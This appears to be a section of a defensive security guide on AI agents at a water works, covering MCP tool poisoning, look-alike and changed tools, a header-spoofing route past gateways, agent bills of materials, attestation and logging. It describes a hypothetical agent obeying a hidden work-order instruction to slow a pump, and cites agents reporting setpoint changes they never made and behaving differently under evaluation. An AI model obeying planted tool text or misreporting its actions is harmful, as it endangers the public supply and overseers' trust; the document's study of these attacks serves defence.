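An attacker can get a malicious tool into use by imitating a good one, describing the tool misleadingly, changing a tool after it has been approved, or corrupting the software a tool is built from. Each method needs a different control.

| Attack | Main control | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike name | Namespace control: only the plant's registry issues names, and it ties each one to a particular server | Staff may register the wrong server |
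| Misleading description | Review, with a standard format | Wording whose effect the reviewer doesn't foresee |
| Change after approval | Pinning: the gateway accepts only the recorded version and hashes | New behaviour on a supplier's computer, behind an unchanged definition |
| Compromised package | The supplier's signature, pinned dependencies and review | Malicious code that the supplier signs unknowingly |

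Names are weak evidence because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets few requirements for them. A tool's name should be unique within its server, but two servers can both offer a tool called "search", and the servers themselves can share a name. MCP therefore advises software that combines several servers to add its own identifier. Descriptions are also weak evidence. In *ProbeID* (2026), hand-written imitation servers copied a genuine tool's description exactly. Software choosing among four identical descriptions could only guess, so it found the genuine tool a quarter of the time.

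*ProbeID* tells such servers apart by sending test calls and comparing the answers with those of the genuine server. An imitation that behaves almost identically takes many more calls to detect. Test calls suit a tool that looks up records, but a test call to the pump-speed tool would change a pump's speed. The water works can instead check the certificate of the server it connects to.

Pinning works well against changes made after approval, as long as the plant runs the software on its own machines. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, notes that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes, so the gateway has to make the comparison. If the tool runs on a supplier's server, the gateway can hash only the definition. The supplier, or somebody who has broken into the server, could change how the tool works without changing the definition. This is a strong reason to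 run a tool that controls pumps inside the plant.

A supplier's signature shows who released a package. In ETDI, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, suppliers sign versioned tool definitions that include the permissions each tool needs. This stops an outsider from altering a definition on its way to the plant, but not an attacker who controls the supplier's signing process. A waiting period helps against that kind of attacker. Mythos 5's malicious package was on PyPI for only about an hour, so a plant that waited a week before considering new releases would never have installed it. The plant can also restrict what the tool's own process can access, as AgentBound, another system in the survey, does for MCP servers. At the water works, the software behind a weather tool could then reach the weather service but nothing on the plant network.

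### What surveys of public servers found

MCP has an official public registry in which anyone can list a server. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 listed servers in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353. After correction for false alarms, about 7.6% had a serious weakness. The most common weakness was accepting requests from the network without proper access control.

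The results on change matter more for a tool registry. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or the destination of their traffic while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, which may be innocent, but 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these moves was malicious, but points out that neither the registry nor a client could distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared. The public registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so it can't be used to detect changes to a tool's description or inputs.

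Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested live servers instead of source code. Across four scans in July 2026, Padilla found 640 servers on the public internet and tested 414. Of these, 91.8% lacked OAuth, though some used fixed keys or tokens instead. In the scan that recorded access without credentials, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools to callers who had none.

The surveys report widely different rates of poisoned tools. The table includes figures from an earlier survey by Hasan and colleagues, as reported in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026).

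| Survey | Servers examined | Method | Servers with signs of tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 | Analysis of open-source code | 5.5% |
| Kraishan | 14,353 | Search for known patterns in code | None |
| Padilla | 414 | Tests on live servers | 47 (11.4%) |

The real share of poisoned servers remains unknown. Kraishan's count of zero offers limited reassurance because the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, about a third, and could detect only obvious wording. Padilla tested for more, including tools that changed within 30 seconds without notice, which may explain some of the gap between the two results. But Padilla doesn't report how often the tests were wrong, and Kraishan found that one of the census's own detectors, for command injection, was wrong in 35 of 42 cases.

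None of these surveys covers industrial equipment, and a plant would rarely connect its PLCs to a public server. But they do show that a plant cannot assume a server has been reviewed because it is listed in the public registry. Popularity is also a poor substitute for review, since Kraishan found no correlation between the number of stars users gave a server's code and the number of problems in it.

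### Measured attack and defence rates

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested 45 attack scenarios on every combination of 12 agent frameworks and 18 models, for a total of 9,720 tests. The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of them, or 21.7%. The study reports a rate of 22.9%, presumably because it leaves out tests that didn't finish.

"Succeeded" covers three different outcomes. In 64.9% of the successes, the agent sent a call the attacker wanted. In another 23.0%, the attacker's server also received a connection. The researchers confirmed that a secret had reached the attacker in only the remaining 12.1%, which is about 256 tests, or fewer than 3% of the total. That smaller figure is the relevant one for an owner worried about leaked passwords. For a pump, the overall success rate is more relevant, because a single unwanted call can be the whole attack. The study also found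 no deliberate defence against poisoned tools in any of the 12 frameworks, so a plant can't assume its agent software contains one.

More capable models may not solve the problem. *Weighing the Envelope* summarises MCPTox, a benchmark of 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers and 353 real tools. The 20 agents tested generally failed to resist the attacks, and more capable models were often easier to exploit, perhaps because they follow instructions more reliably.

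Defences outside the model can help considerably. In one test on the model GLM-4.6, *A2M* (2026) reports that a defence that tracks information flow cut the attack success rate from 64–93%, depending on the attacker's goal, to 11–23%. That rate is still far too high for a tool that controls a pump.

All such figures depend on what the testers count. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns that even a fully reproducible MCP test can report an outcome that its own labels partly determine. For example, if testers label a tool malicious and count every call to it as a successful attack, they measure how often the tool is called, not how often harm follows. The tests also used ordinary software, not industrial equipment. The models' susceptibility probably carries over to a plant, but the rate of harm does not, as with other prompt-injection tests.

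### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

A gateway can enforce an allow-list by removing unapproved tools from the list the agent receives, by refusing calls to those tools, or both. The specification permits removing tools from the list, since the list may depend on the caller's authorization.

| | Hiding only | Refusing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unapproved description reaches the model | No | Yes | No |
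| A call to an unapproved tool reaches the server | Yes | No | No |

Hiding tools keeps the model from wasting effort on ones it cannot use, and keeps poisoned descriptions out of its input. But a hidden tool still works for anyone who knows its name. The pump agent could find the name in a manual, an old list or a message from another agent, or could guess it. Malik and colleagues found that Microsoft's agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope. A thief with the agent's credentials doesn't need the list. Zhou and Zhang distinguish tool availability, which shows what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which governs what it is allowed to invoke.

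A gateway that refuses calls without hiding the tools would block the supplier's weather tool, but the model would still read the remark about running the pumps at 60% and could act on it with the approved tool. The water works needs both measures, and if it can build only one at first, it should refuse the calls.

The July revision of MCP makes it easier to block tool calls. It now requires web requests to carry the tool's name in a header, a short label outside the message body (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Körbächer's *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (2026), written for the Agentic AI Foundation, explains that a gateway can now block a tool without decoding the whole message. Servers can also ask clients to copy chosen inputs into headers.

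An attacker could exploit this shortcut by putting the name of a harmless reading tool in the header and the pump-speed tool in the body. The gateway would approve the reading tool, but the server would run the pump-speed tool. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers requires any server that reads the body to reject a request if the header and body do not match. Servers on older versions of the protocol do not make this comparison, so Körbächer recommends that gateways refuse requests that use those versions or inspect them in full.

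The pump agent's gateway has to read every message in full, because the protocol allows clients to copy text, whole numbers and true-or-false values into headers, but not decimals. A speed of 66.7% would therefore appear only in the body. The agent makes only a few requests an hour, so the gateway has time to do this.

### General tools that defeat an allow-list

An allow-list restricts an agent only if each tool on it does something specific. A command shell can run any command on a computer. If the pump agent's list contains only "read pump history" and "run command", it still permits almost anything. Through the shell, the agent could read files, copy passwords or send its own Modbus message to a PLC. Padilla counted 687 tools on the 640 public servers that advertised this ability and required no credentials.

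A raw protocol write is the industrial equivalent. Compare the pump-speed tool with a tool that writes any value to any Modbus register:

| Tool | Choices | Possible requests |
|---|---|---|
| Pump-speed tool, in steps of 0.1% | 3 pumps × 201 speeds | 603 |
| Raw register write | 65,536 registers × 65,536 values | About 4.3 billion |

An engineer can consider all 603 requests, since they differ only in the pump and the speed. Nobody can do that for the raw write, because its effects depend on what each register controls in that particular PLC, and a new PLC program can change those effects without any change to the tool. At the water works, the filter in front of the PLC would still block most of these writes, but the allow-list would add no protection.

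If the owner cannot fill in a tool's "input limits" field with rules that a gateway can check, the tool is probably too broad. Writing such rules for a shell is nearly impossible because many permitted programs can start other programs. The owner should replace such a tool with several specific ones. Staff who need a shell for repairs can use one without the agent.

Specific tools can also combine into a general one. A tool that saves files and a tool that runs a saved script together act as a shell, even if a reviewer found each acceptable. *MCPThreatHive* describes attacks in which every tool is legitimate and the harm comes from the sequence. Reviewers therefore have to check an agent's whole list whenever they add a tool to it.

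### MCP servers for industrial equipment

Developers have already connected MCP to industrial protocols. *IndustriConnect* (2026) presents a set of MCP servers that translate tool calls into each protocol's commands. The Modbus server has 17 tools, including ones for reading and writing registers. The OPC UA server has seven, which let an agent browse a server's variables. The simulated OPC UA device used for testing has eight read-only sensors, six writable actuators, and five methods (named operations that a caller can start).

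A setting in each server's environment controls whether it accepts writes, and the tests included writes that the server was supposed to refuse. The designers ran the tests on simulated equipment, which is the right place to start but doesn't show how the servers would behave on a live plant. The setting applies to the whole server, so if the water works enabled writing for the pump agent, any other agent connected to that server could write too, unless the gateway refused the write.

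The water works could still use such a server for reading. It would approve only the reading tools, run the server with writing disabled, and set the filter to block write messages from that machine, which is easy because Modbus uses different function codes for reads and writes. Speed changes would go only through the plant's own pump-speed tool.

Industrial tools are safer when they call methods than when they write to registers. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes agents that use MCP tools to start OPC UA methods, each representing one machine skill. A method has a name and defined inputs, and the machine's own program controls how it is carried out. A "set pump speed" method can enforce its own limits, whereas a register accepts any number. This protection depends on how the method is designed, and one called "execute program" would be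 as general as a shell.

The risk also depends on where the MCP client runs. *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025) proposes a factory design in which SCADA and other control systems act as MCP clients connected directly to an LLM. Each request to the LLM includes the available servers, so a poisoned description from any of them would reach a model that works through the operators' control system. The water works avoids this by keeping agents off its SCADA server.

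### Fixed lists and discovery at run time

A public catalogue helps people find tools, and anyone can add a server to it. An approved registry determines which tools a plant will run, and only the plant's reviewers can add to it, even if it uses the same software as the catalogue. The registry holds its own copy of each package so that a tool keeps working if its publisher deletes it. Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later.

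Some owners would rather let an agent look for tools as it works. An agent that investigates unfamiliar faults might need a vibration analysis one day and a chemistry calculation the next, and nobody can predict every tool it will need. Fixed lists also go out of date. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an incomplete or outdated list can give agents more access than intended. If adding a tool takes weeks, engineers may be tempted to approve a command shell to avoid asking again. Letting the tool teams write their own rules, as Microsoft does, could shorten that delay.

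The case for open discovery is weak in a plant because it lets strangers add text to the model's input and code to the plant's computers without review. The fault-finding agent can get most of the benefit by searching only the approved registry. It could still find a vibration tool it has never used before, but only one that the reviewers have already examined and that its read-only role permits.

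The pump agent does not need to discover tools. Its job requires the same few every day, so the gateway can give it a fixed list. MCP servers can send a notice when their tools change, and an ordinary client responds by fetching the new list. At the water works, an unexpected notice should trigger an alarm in the control room, because the pump agent's tools should change only during a planned update.

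## Bills of materials for AI agents

The tool registry records which tools the pump agent may call. The agent also includes an AI model, standing instructions and perhaps dozens of software libraries, and a change to any of them could affect the pumps. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An agent bill of materials adds parts that an ordinary SBOM leaves out, such as tools and memory. Most guidance on both comes from ordinary software and office IT. It applies well to an agent on a plant server, but less well to a 20-year-old PLC whose supplier never kept such a list.

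### Matching components to known flaws

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which 17 partner organisations helped to write, sets out 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM, including its author, its date and the tool that generated it. The other eight record each component's name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, file hash, hash algorithm and relationship to other components. The relationships matter because a component can contain others that the engineer who installed it may not know about. For example, the pump agent might read the historian through a library that uses another library to decompress data.

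Suppose the agents at the water works use an invented library called histread, and researchers find a flaw in it.

1. A public vulnerability database announces that versions of histread before 2.3.4 let an attacker run commands.
2. A scanner searches the plant's SBOMs for the library's identifier. A common type, the package URL, combines the source, name and version, as in `pkg:pypi/histread@2.3.1`.
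3. The scanner finds version 2.3.1 in the agent that drafts work orders and version 2.3.4 in the pump agent. Only the drafting agent has the flawed version.
4. The drafting agent's supplier issues a statement in a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). It might say that the flaw does not affect the product, because the agent never uses the faulty function.
5. If the flaw does affect the agent, staff update it or disconnect it.

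CISA also wants owners to be able to draw conclusions from a missing entry. If histread is not on the fault-finding agent's list, the owner should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect that agent, which is possible only if the list is complete. The 2021 edition, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, required only the components that a program uses directly, while CISA's also covers indirect ones.

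### What an ordinary SBOM misses in an agent

An agent's behaviour can change while every library stays the same.

| Part of the agent | A change that could affect the pumps |
|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model, and the new one prefers larger speed changes |
| System prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before each task) | Someone deletes the order to alert the control room after two failed retries |
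| Tools | An update adds a tool that stops a pump |
| Permissions | The speed range widens from 60–80% to 0–100% |
| Memory | The agent saves a false note that P-102 must run slowly |
| Data sources | The demand figure now comes from a different meter |
| Outside services | A demand forecast moves to another company's server |

None of these changes would alter an SBOM that listed only software libraries. Codacy, which sells software for checking code, gives a similar example in *What Is an AgBOM?*, where a developer gives an agent write access by editing one block of settings. Ordinary dependency scanners don't interpret such settings. CISA's rules allow an SBOM to include configuration files, but a hash of such a file shows only that the file changed, not that the agent can now stop a pump.

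### CycloneDX, SPDX and the minimum elements

CISA names two widely used SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX (System Package Data Exchange). CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, and is also a standard of the industry body Ecma International. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published an edition of it in 2021.

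Both formats have fields for AI models. CycloneDX has one component type for machine-learning models and another for data, and it can attach a "model card" that describes a model's training, performance and limitations. It also has a section for services, with their network addresses and the direction in which data flows. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has fields for AI and for datasets, including the type of model, its limitations, an assessment of its safety risk, and whether the system can act without a person. The 2021 ISO edition of SPDX predates these fields, so a contract that asks for that edition would not require them.

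Suppliers may not all use an available field in the same way. sbomqs' *Minimum Elements*, written by a developer of software that scores SBOMs, offers a "first take" on mapping a G7 list of AI elements to CycloneDX. Details of how a model was made and used could go in its model card or in a general list of properties. If two suppliers chose differently, a search of one location would miss one supplier's models.

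The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group began this list in 2025 with *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the detailed version, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It has 50 elements in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, signature and date of the list |
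| System | 9 | Components, data flows, outside services |
| Models | 13 | Version, hash, training methods, limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, including tools; link to a hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Access controls, defences against prompt injection |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results, uptime |

The elements are voluntary and supplement those for ordinary software. None specifically covers the system prompt, an agent's memory or its individual permissions. The working group considered adding the system's level of autonomy, which would help people judge how much damage a compromise could do. It decided against a separate element, partly because countries may address autonomy through safety rules instead.

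CISA took part in the G7 work but has not added AI fields to its own minimum elements. In the December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, CISA and its partners state that the minimum elements for AI software are the same as for all software. The July 2026 edition says that AI systems may need more and refers readers to the G7 list. A supplier could therefore meet CISA's minimum without saying how it trained a model or which tools the agent can call. A waterworks that wants this information must ask for the G7 elements by name, and for the prompt, memory and permissions separately.

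### Drafts and products for agents

OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* was designed mainly for agents, unlike the CISA and G7 lists. It proposes an agent bill of materials (AgBOM) that covers software packages, models, capabilities, knowledge sources, memory and tools. OWASP lists adding, removing or changing any of these, except software packages, as a trigger for updating the AgBOM. It wants to use existing formats instead of creating a new one. The CycloneDX version is a working draft, while the SPDX and SWID versions are marked "help wanted". CISA's July 2026 edition dropped SWID from its list of SBOM formats because few people use it for this purpose.

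| Part of the agent | CISA, 2026 | G7, 2026 | OWASP draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | As an ordinary component | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | Yes | No |
| Tools | As ordinary software | As supporting software | Yes |
| Memory | No | Not by name | Yes |
| System prompt | No | No | No |
| Permissions | No | As general access controls | No |
| Autonomy | No | Considered, left out | No |

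The example in OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX* shows how early this work is. It describes an agent that summarises financial information and stores the model's name, the memory system and a search tool's "read-only" scope as free-form name-value pairs. Another supplier could call the same property "access" instead of "scope", and a scanner would not connect the two. The example also uses "service" and "tool" as component types, which do not exist in CycloneDX 1.6, the version it declares, so a strict validator would reject it.

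Sources also disagree about what an AgBOM is for. OWASP's draft mostly lists components. Codacy describes the AgBOM as a record of the agent's authority, including its credentials, the actions that need a person's approval, and where it may send data. Codacy also quotes a proposal made to CycloneDX in early 2026 that would cover both components and authority. For the pump agent, authority matters more, but the gateway's rules already record it, and a second copy could become outdated. The bill of materials can identify the version of those rules instead.

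Several products already generate bills of materials for AI agents. The agent-bom scanner exports CycloneDX and SPDX, and Firmis uses CycloneDX 1.7. Joch's *AgBOM* says that it implements OWASP's specification in CycloneDX, SPDX and SWID, but OWASP is still looking for people to write two of those versions. Joch must have devised its own layout for those two, which other software may not understand. Because there is no finished AgBOM standard, a buyer should treat "supports AgBOM" as a description of one product.

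### A list for the pump agent

A short bill of materials for the pump agent could look like this. "Free text" means the format can hold the information but has no field with an agreed meaning for it.

| Part | Entry | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Pump-speed agent 2.1.0, hash 7c20…e94b | Own field | Own field |
| Library | histread 2.3.4, with hash and licence | Own field | Own field |
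| Model | Name, version 3.2, hash of weights a6d1…57f0 | Own field | Own field |
| System prompt | Version 14, hash d518…3b7a | As a file | As a file |
| Pump-speed tool | Version 1.4.2, hash of definition 9f3a…c21e | As a file or service | As a file |
| Permissions | Gateway rules for this agent, version 9 | Free text | Free text |
| Memory | 30 days of its own speed changes, on the agent's server | Free text | Free text |
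| Data source | Historian: flows, speeds, tank levels | As a service | Free text |
| Outside service | Demand forecast from head office | As a service | Free text |
| Autonomy | Acts alone between 60% and 80% | Free text | Yes or no only |

The formats describe libraries and models best, and permissions and memory least well. To work around this, the water works can choose one name for each free-text entry and use it for all its agents. Its own software can then search the entries, but a supplier's software probably can't.

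The bill of materials is sensitive because an attacker could use it to learn which library versions to look up and which server holds the agent's memory. The owner should protect it the same way as network diagrams, but let the plant's own scanners read it.

### Buying a product

Before the water works buys an agent, its engineers can check the supplier's bill of materials for old libraries with known flaws and for cloud services the sales presentation did not mention. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using CISA's SBOM guidance when buying agentic systems. CISA and its partners advise plant owners to ask OT suppliers for an SBOM and to find out where the supplier hosts its models. They also want suppliers to notify customers if they discover that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Vulnerability databases may not record such a problem, because the software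 may be working as written.

CISA wants a bill of materials to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. A supplier that writes "unknown" for its model's version doesn't control the version, whereas one that writes "withheld" may be willing to disclose it under a confidentiality agreement. *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*, from WaterISAC, the US water sector's centre for sharing security information, suggests that the G7 elements can help utilities see which outside services an AI tool relies on and how it uses their data.

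The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes an SBOM compulsory for manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. The list must be in a commonly used, machine-readable format and cover at least the top-level dependencies. The 2021 minimum elements set the same depth, which CISA's 2026 edition has since extended. As adopted in October 2024, the Act has these dates:

| Date | What applies |
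|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties, including the SBOM |

The SBOM is part of the technical documentation, which authorities can demand. The Act doesn't require a manufacturer to give it to customers, so the water works still needs a contract clause to obtain it. The Act also doesn't require an entry for the system prompt or the agent's permissions. A PLC sold before December 2027 is generally exempt from the SBOM requirement unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it. The Act also doesn't cover an agent that the water works builds only for its own use, because nobody places it on the market.

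The G7 elements are not legally binding, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note, suggests that following them could help companies meet some duties under the separate EU AI Act.

### Finding affected agents

Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft considers risk management and incident response the most routine uses of AI bills of materials. When a flaw appears, a company with agents at 40 sites can search 40 lists in seconds instead of telephoning each site. Firmis makes the same argument for malicious tools, which an ordinary SBOM may not show. If the lists include model versions and prompts, the company could also find every agent that uses a particular one.

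CISA asks authors to state whether they made the list before, during or after the build, the process that turns source code into a running program. The list can still miss software that arrives later. One made when the security company installed its scanner, for example, would not have included the malicious package from Mythos 5 that the scanner later ran. To find such packages, an owner needs records of what a program downloads and runs after the list is made. An agent that can install software raises the same problem, which is another reason not to give the pump agent that ability.

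### Comparing the declared agent with the running one

The water works can compare the pump agent's approved list with what is actually running, for example every night at 02:00.

| Part | Approved | Running | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | 7c20…e94b | 7c20…e94b | The SPIRE process on its server |
| Model weights | a6d1…57f0 | a6d1…57f0 | The model server |
| System prompt | d518…3b7a | 0e6f…91c4 | The operating system |
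| Tool definition | 9f3a…c21e | 9f3a…c21e | The gateway |

The prompt does not match the list. Someone may have edited the prompt legitimately and forgotten to update the list, or an intruder may have changed it. The gateway should refuse the agent's requests until an engineer finds out which happened, and the pumps can stay at their last speeds in the meantime.

Each value in the table comes from outside the agent, because an agent should not report its own components. A hijacked agent could copy the approved hashes into its answer, and one that has not been hijacked might still be wrong. In Joo and Kim's experiment, agents reported setpoint changes they had never made.

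Memory is harder to compare with the bill of materials because it changes during normal work, so a new hash each night is not a sign of an attack. The owner can still check that the memory is in the right place and below a size limit. Restricting what the agent may save, for instance to pump numbers, speeds and times, is a better safeguard because it leaves nowhere to store a false instruction.

### Signatures and attestation

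A digital signature on the list shows that a particular organisation signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is accurate or describes the agent on the server. A supplier can sign a list in good faith with half the libraries missing. CISA distinguishes the list's author from the component's producer, which may be a different organisation. For example, a consultant who scans the pump agent from outside can sign the resulting list, but has less direct knowledge of the software than the supplier.

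Attestation is signed evidence about how someone built a piece of software or what a computer is running. A build attestation comes from the system that assembled the agent. It states that this system produced a file with hash 7c20…e94b from a particular version of the source code. A runtime attestation can use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server:

1. As the server starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it, and sends the hash to the chip.
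2. The chip combines every new hash with the value it already holds:

   new value = hash(old value followed by new hash)

Software cannot set the chip's value directly, so a program that runs later cannot erase an earlier entry without restarting the server. The gateway sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it together with its current value. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an earlier answer. The gateway then checks the signature and compares the value with the one it expects from the approved list.

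| Evidence | Who signs | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed list | The list's author | Who issued the list, and that it is unaltered | Whether the list is accurate |
| Build attestation | The build system | Which source code produced the file | Whether the plant runs that file |
| Runtime attestation | A chip in the server | Which files the server loaded | What happened after loading |

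For the pump agent, the startup process has to include the prompt and the model's weights as well as the program. Otherwise an intruder could change the prompt without changing the chip's report. Attestation cannot detect an attack that takes over the program in memory after it has loaded. It also does not detect a contractor's hidden instruction, because an agent that obeys it is still running exactly the approved software.

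Old PLCs have no such chip, so the chain of evidence ends at the agent's server or the gateway. If the PLC's program can be read out, an engineer can still compare it with the approved version.

### Reconstructing an incident

In the earlier example, P-102 ran too slowly because the pump agent had set it to 62% at 02:10. The gateway's record identifies the agent but not the model, prompt and tools it was using. If the water works keeps every version of the agent's bill of materials with its date, an investigator can find the version in force at 02:10 and compare it with the one before. The comparison might reveal a new prompt that an engineer installed the previous afternoon.

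The investigator can then run the old and new versions many times each on a simulated plant with the same readings, because an LLM's answers vary between runs. If the agent chose 62% in 40 of 50 runs with the new prompt and in 2 of 50 with the old one, the new prompt would be the likely cause.

Repeating the test requires the components themselves as well as their hashes, because nobody can recover the wording of prompt version 14 from its hash. The water works should archive each prompt, tool definition and set of weights with the bill of materials that lists it, and save a copy of the agent's memory when an incident occurs. If the model ran on a supplier's servers and the supplier has since withdrawn it, the plant cannot repeat the test.

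### How accurate existing lists are

In the July 2026 edition of its minimum elements, CISA says the technology has improved so much since 2021 that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate", but it cites no measurement to support this. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested four popular generators on 7,876 open-source projects. All four left out dependencies, and they produced inconsistent lists for the same projects.

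Such errors often occur because generators read a project's configuration files, not the installed software. A file might specify "histread, version 2 or later", which does not show whether the server has 2.3.1, which has the flaw, or 2.3.4, which does not. Tools may have improved since the study, and a list made by the supplier during the build should be more accurate than one reconstructed afterwards. But given the results, it is risky to treat a missing entry as proof of safety.

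The water works could run two different generators on the installed agent and investigate every difference between their lists. CISA suggests analysing the program files to detect components that the list omits. Neither method would find everything. If each generator independently missed 10% of components, about 1% would be missed by both (0.1 × 0.1). But generators that read the same files tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual share would be higher.

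An incomplete list still has some value. A list that omits ten libraries can show that the drafting agent contains a flawed version of histread, but it can't rule out flaws in those ten.

### Secret prompts and models that change

Suppliers may refuse to disclose their system prompts because competitors could copy them or attackers could study them. A supplier can instead publish a hash of the prompt, which would let the water works detect a change but not judge whether the prompt was sensible. An independent assessor could read the prompt under a confidentiality agreement and sign a statement about that particular hash. This may be enough for an agent that only drafts work orders. If the agent changes pump speeds, the owner has a good case for insisting on the full text, since the prompt is in effect part of the operating instructions.

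Hosted models are a harder problem because, as Ngo points out, components behind a supplier's interface may be undocumented and impossible to verify. CISA tells authors to write "unknown" for the hash of a file they cannot access, which is usually the case for a model on somebody else's servers. CISA also acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that a new list for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer.

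Such changes can make two versions of a service with the same name perform very differently. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The models are old and the task has little to do with industrial equipment.

The water works has several ways to reduce this risk:

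- It can request a fixed, dated model version and a contract that requires notice before the supplier withdraws it.
- It can record the version that the service reports with each answer, although it has to take the supplier's word for it.
- It can send the model the same set of test cases every night and look for unusual changes in the answers.
- It can run the model on its own server, where it can check the weights.

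The last option costs more and may mean using a less capable model, but the pump agent's task is simple. CISA and its partners likewise advise owners to ask whether a product can run at the plant without constant access to the supplier's cloud.

### The list in an assurance argument

A complete list of an agent's parts doesn't show how the agent will behave, just as a list of a pump's parts doesn't show how much water the pump will deliver. Engineers in hazardous industries address this by writing an assurance argument, in which they state a claim, break it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each. For the pump agent, the main claim might be that connecting it doesn't make a water shortage significantly more likely.

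| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The running agent is the one that engineers tested | Bill of materials, signature, attestation |
| It has no known flaw that an attacker could use | Bill of materials matched to databases, VEX statements |
| It chooses sensible speeds in normal and faulty conditions | Tests on a simulated plant |
| The gateway refuses unsafe requests, whatever the agent does | Tests that treat the agent as an attacker |
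| Operators can maintain the supply without the agent | Drills |

The list directly supports the first two claims and links the test results to the installed agent. Without it, an engineer might test model version 3.1 in spring, version 3.2 might be running the pumps by autumn, and nobody would notice that the test results no longer applied.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend testing agents under varied conditions, including different tools, models, levels of autonomy and timing, with and without other agents. At the water works, that could mean running the pump agent with the historian unavailable, with a faulty flow meter, and alongside the drafting agent, whose work orders it reads. The agencies also warn that an agent may behave differently during evaluation. Engineers can check for this by comparing the agent's choices on the simulated plant with its choices at the real plant while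 it only recommends speeds.

The number of test runs limits what testing can establish about an agent. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% shows that, after *n* runs without a failure, the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures a day, at 144 decisions |
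|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.014 |

The last column assumes one decision every 10 minutes. At half a minute per run, 30,000 runs would take about 10 days on one simulator. The calculation also assumes the tests resemble conditions at the plant and that nobody is trying to make the agent fail. An attacker would choose inputs that the tests missed, so the argument has to depend heavily on the gateway's rules.

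Engineers should choose which tests to repeat based on which item on the list has changed. A new version of histread requires a check that the agent still reads the historian correctly. A new model, prompt or tool description can alter any decision the agent makes, so the engineers should repeat the full set of behaviour tests. A new speed range requires tests of the gateway first. If a supplier replaces its hosted model every month and the full set takes 10 days, the agent would spend about a third of its time running on a model that the plant had not finished testing. A contract that lets the plant stay on the old version until the tests are complete would prevent this.

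## Logging agents' actions and withdrawing their access

Testing cannot rule out misuse, so the water works must also be able to reconstruct what the pump agent did and stop the agent without harming the supply. Suppose that at 14:00 P-102 is running at 78% and the other two pumps at 61%, together delivering the 250 litres a second the town needs. A faulty meter has left the gateway's demand figure at the night-time value of 200 litres a second. The pump agent reads a hidden instruction in a work order and starts to slow P-102, and the demand rule allows the change.

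### The record of one speed change

The first cut takes P-102 from 78% to 73%. To reconstruct it, an investigator needs entries from several systems:

| Item | Entry | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | engineer-17, through standing approval 14 | Authorization server |
| Agent | pump-agent, with its certificate number | Gateway |
| Model and prompt | Model version 3.2, prompt version 14 | Model server, agent's host |
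| Text the agent had read | The work order, in full | Agent's host |
| Tool | request_speed, version 1.4.2 | Gateway |
| Parameters | P-102, 73% | Gateway |
| Permission decision | Allowed under rules version 9, with demand taken as 200 | Gateway |
| Command sent | 14:00:03, value 730 to register 2 | Gateway, network recorder |
| Measured result | Register reads 730; flow falls from 97.5 to 91.25 litres a second | Gateway, flow meter |

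The permission entry includes the demand figure because "allowed" alone would not show why the rule failed. The result needs two measurements because the register shows only that the PLC stored the number, and it would still read 730 if the pump's motor drive had failed.

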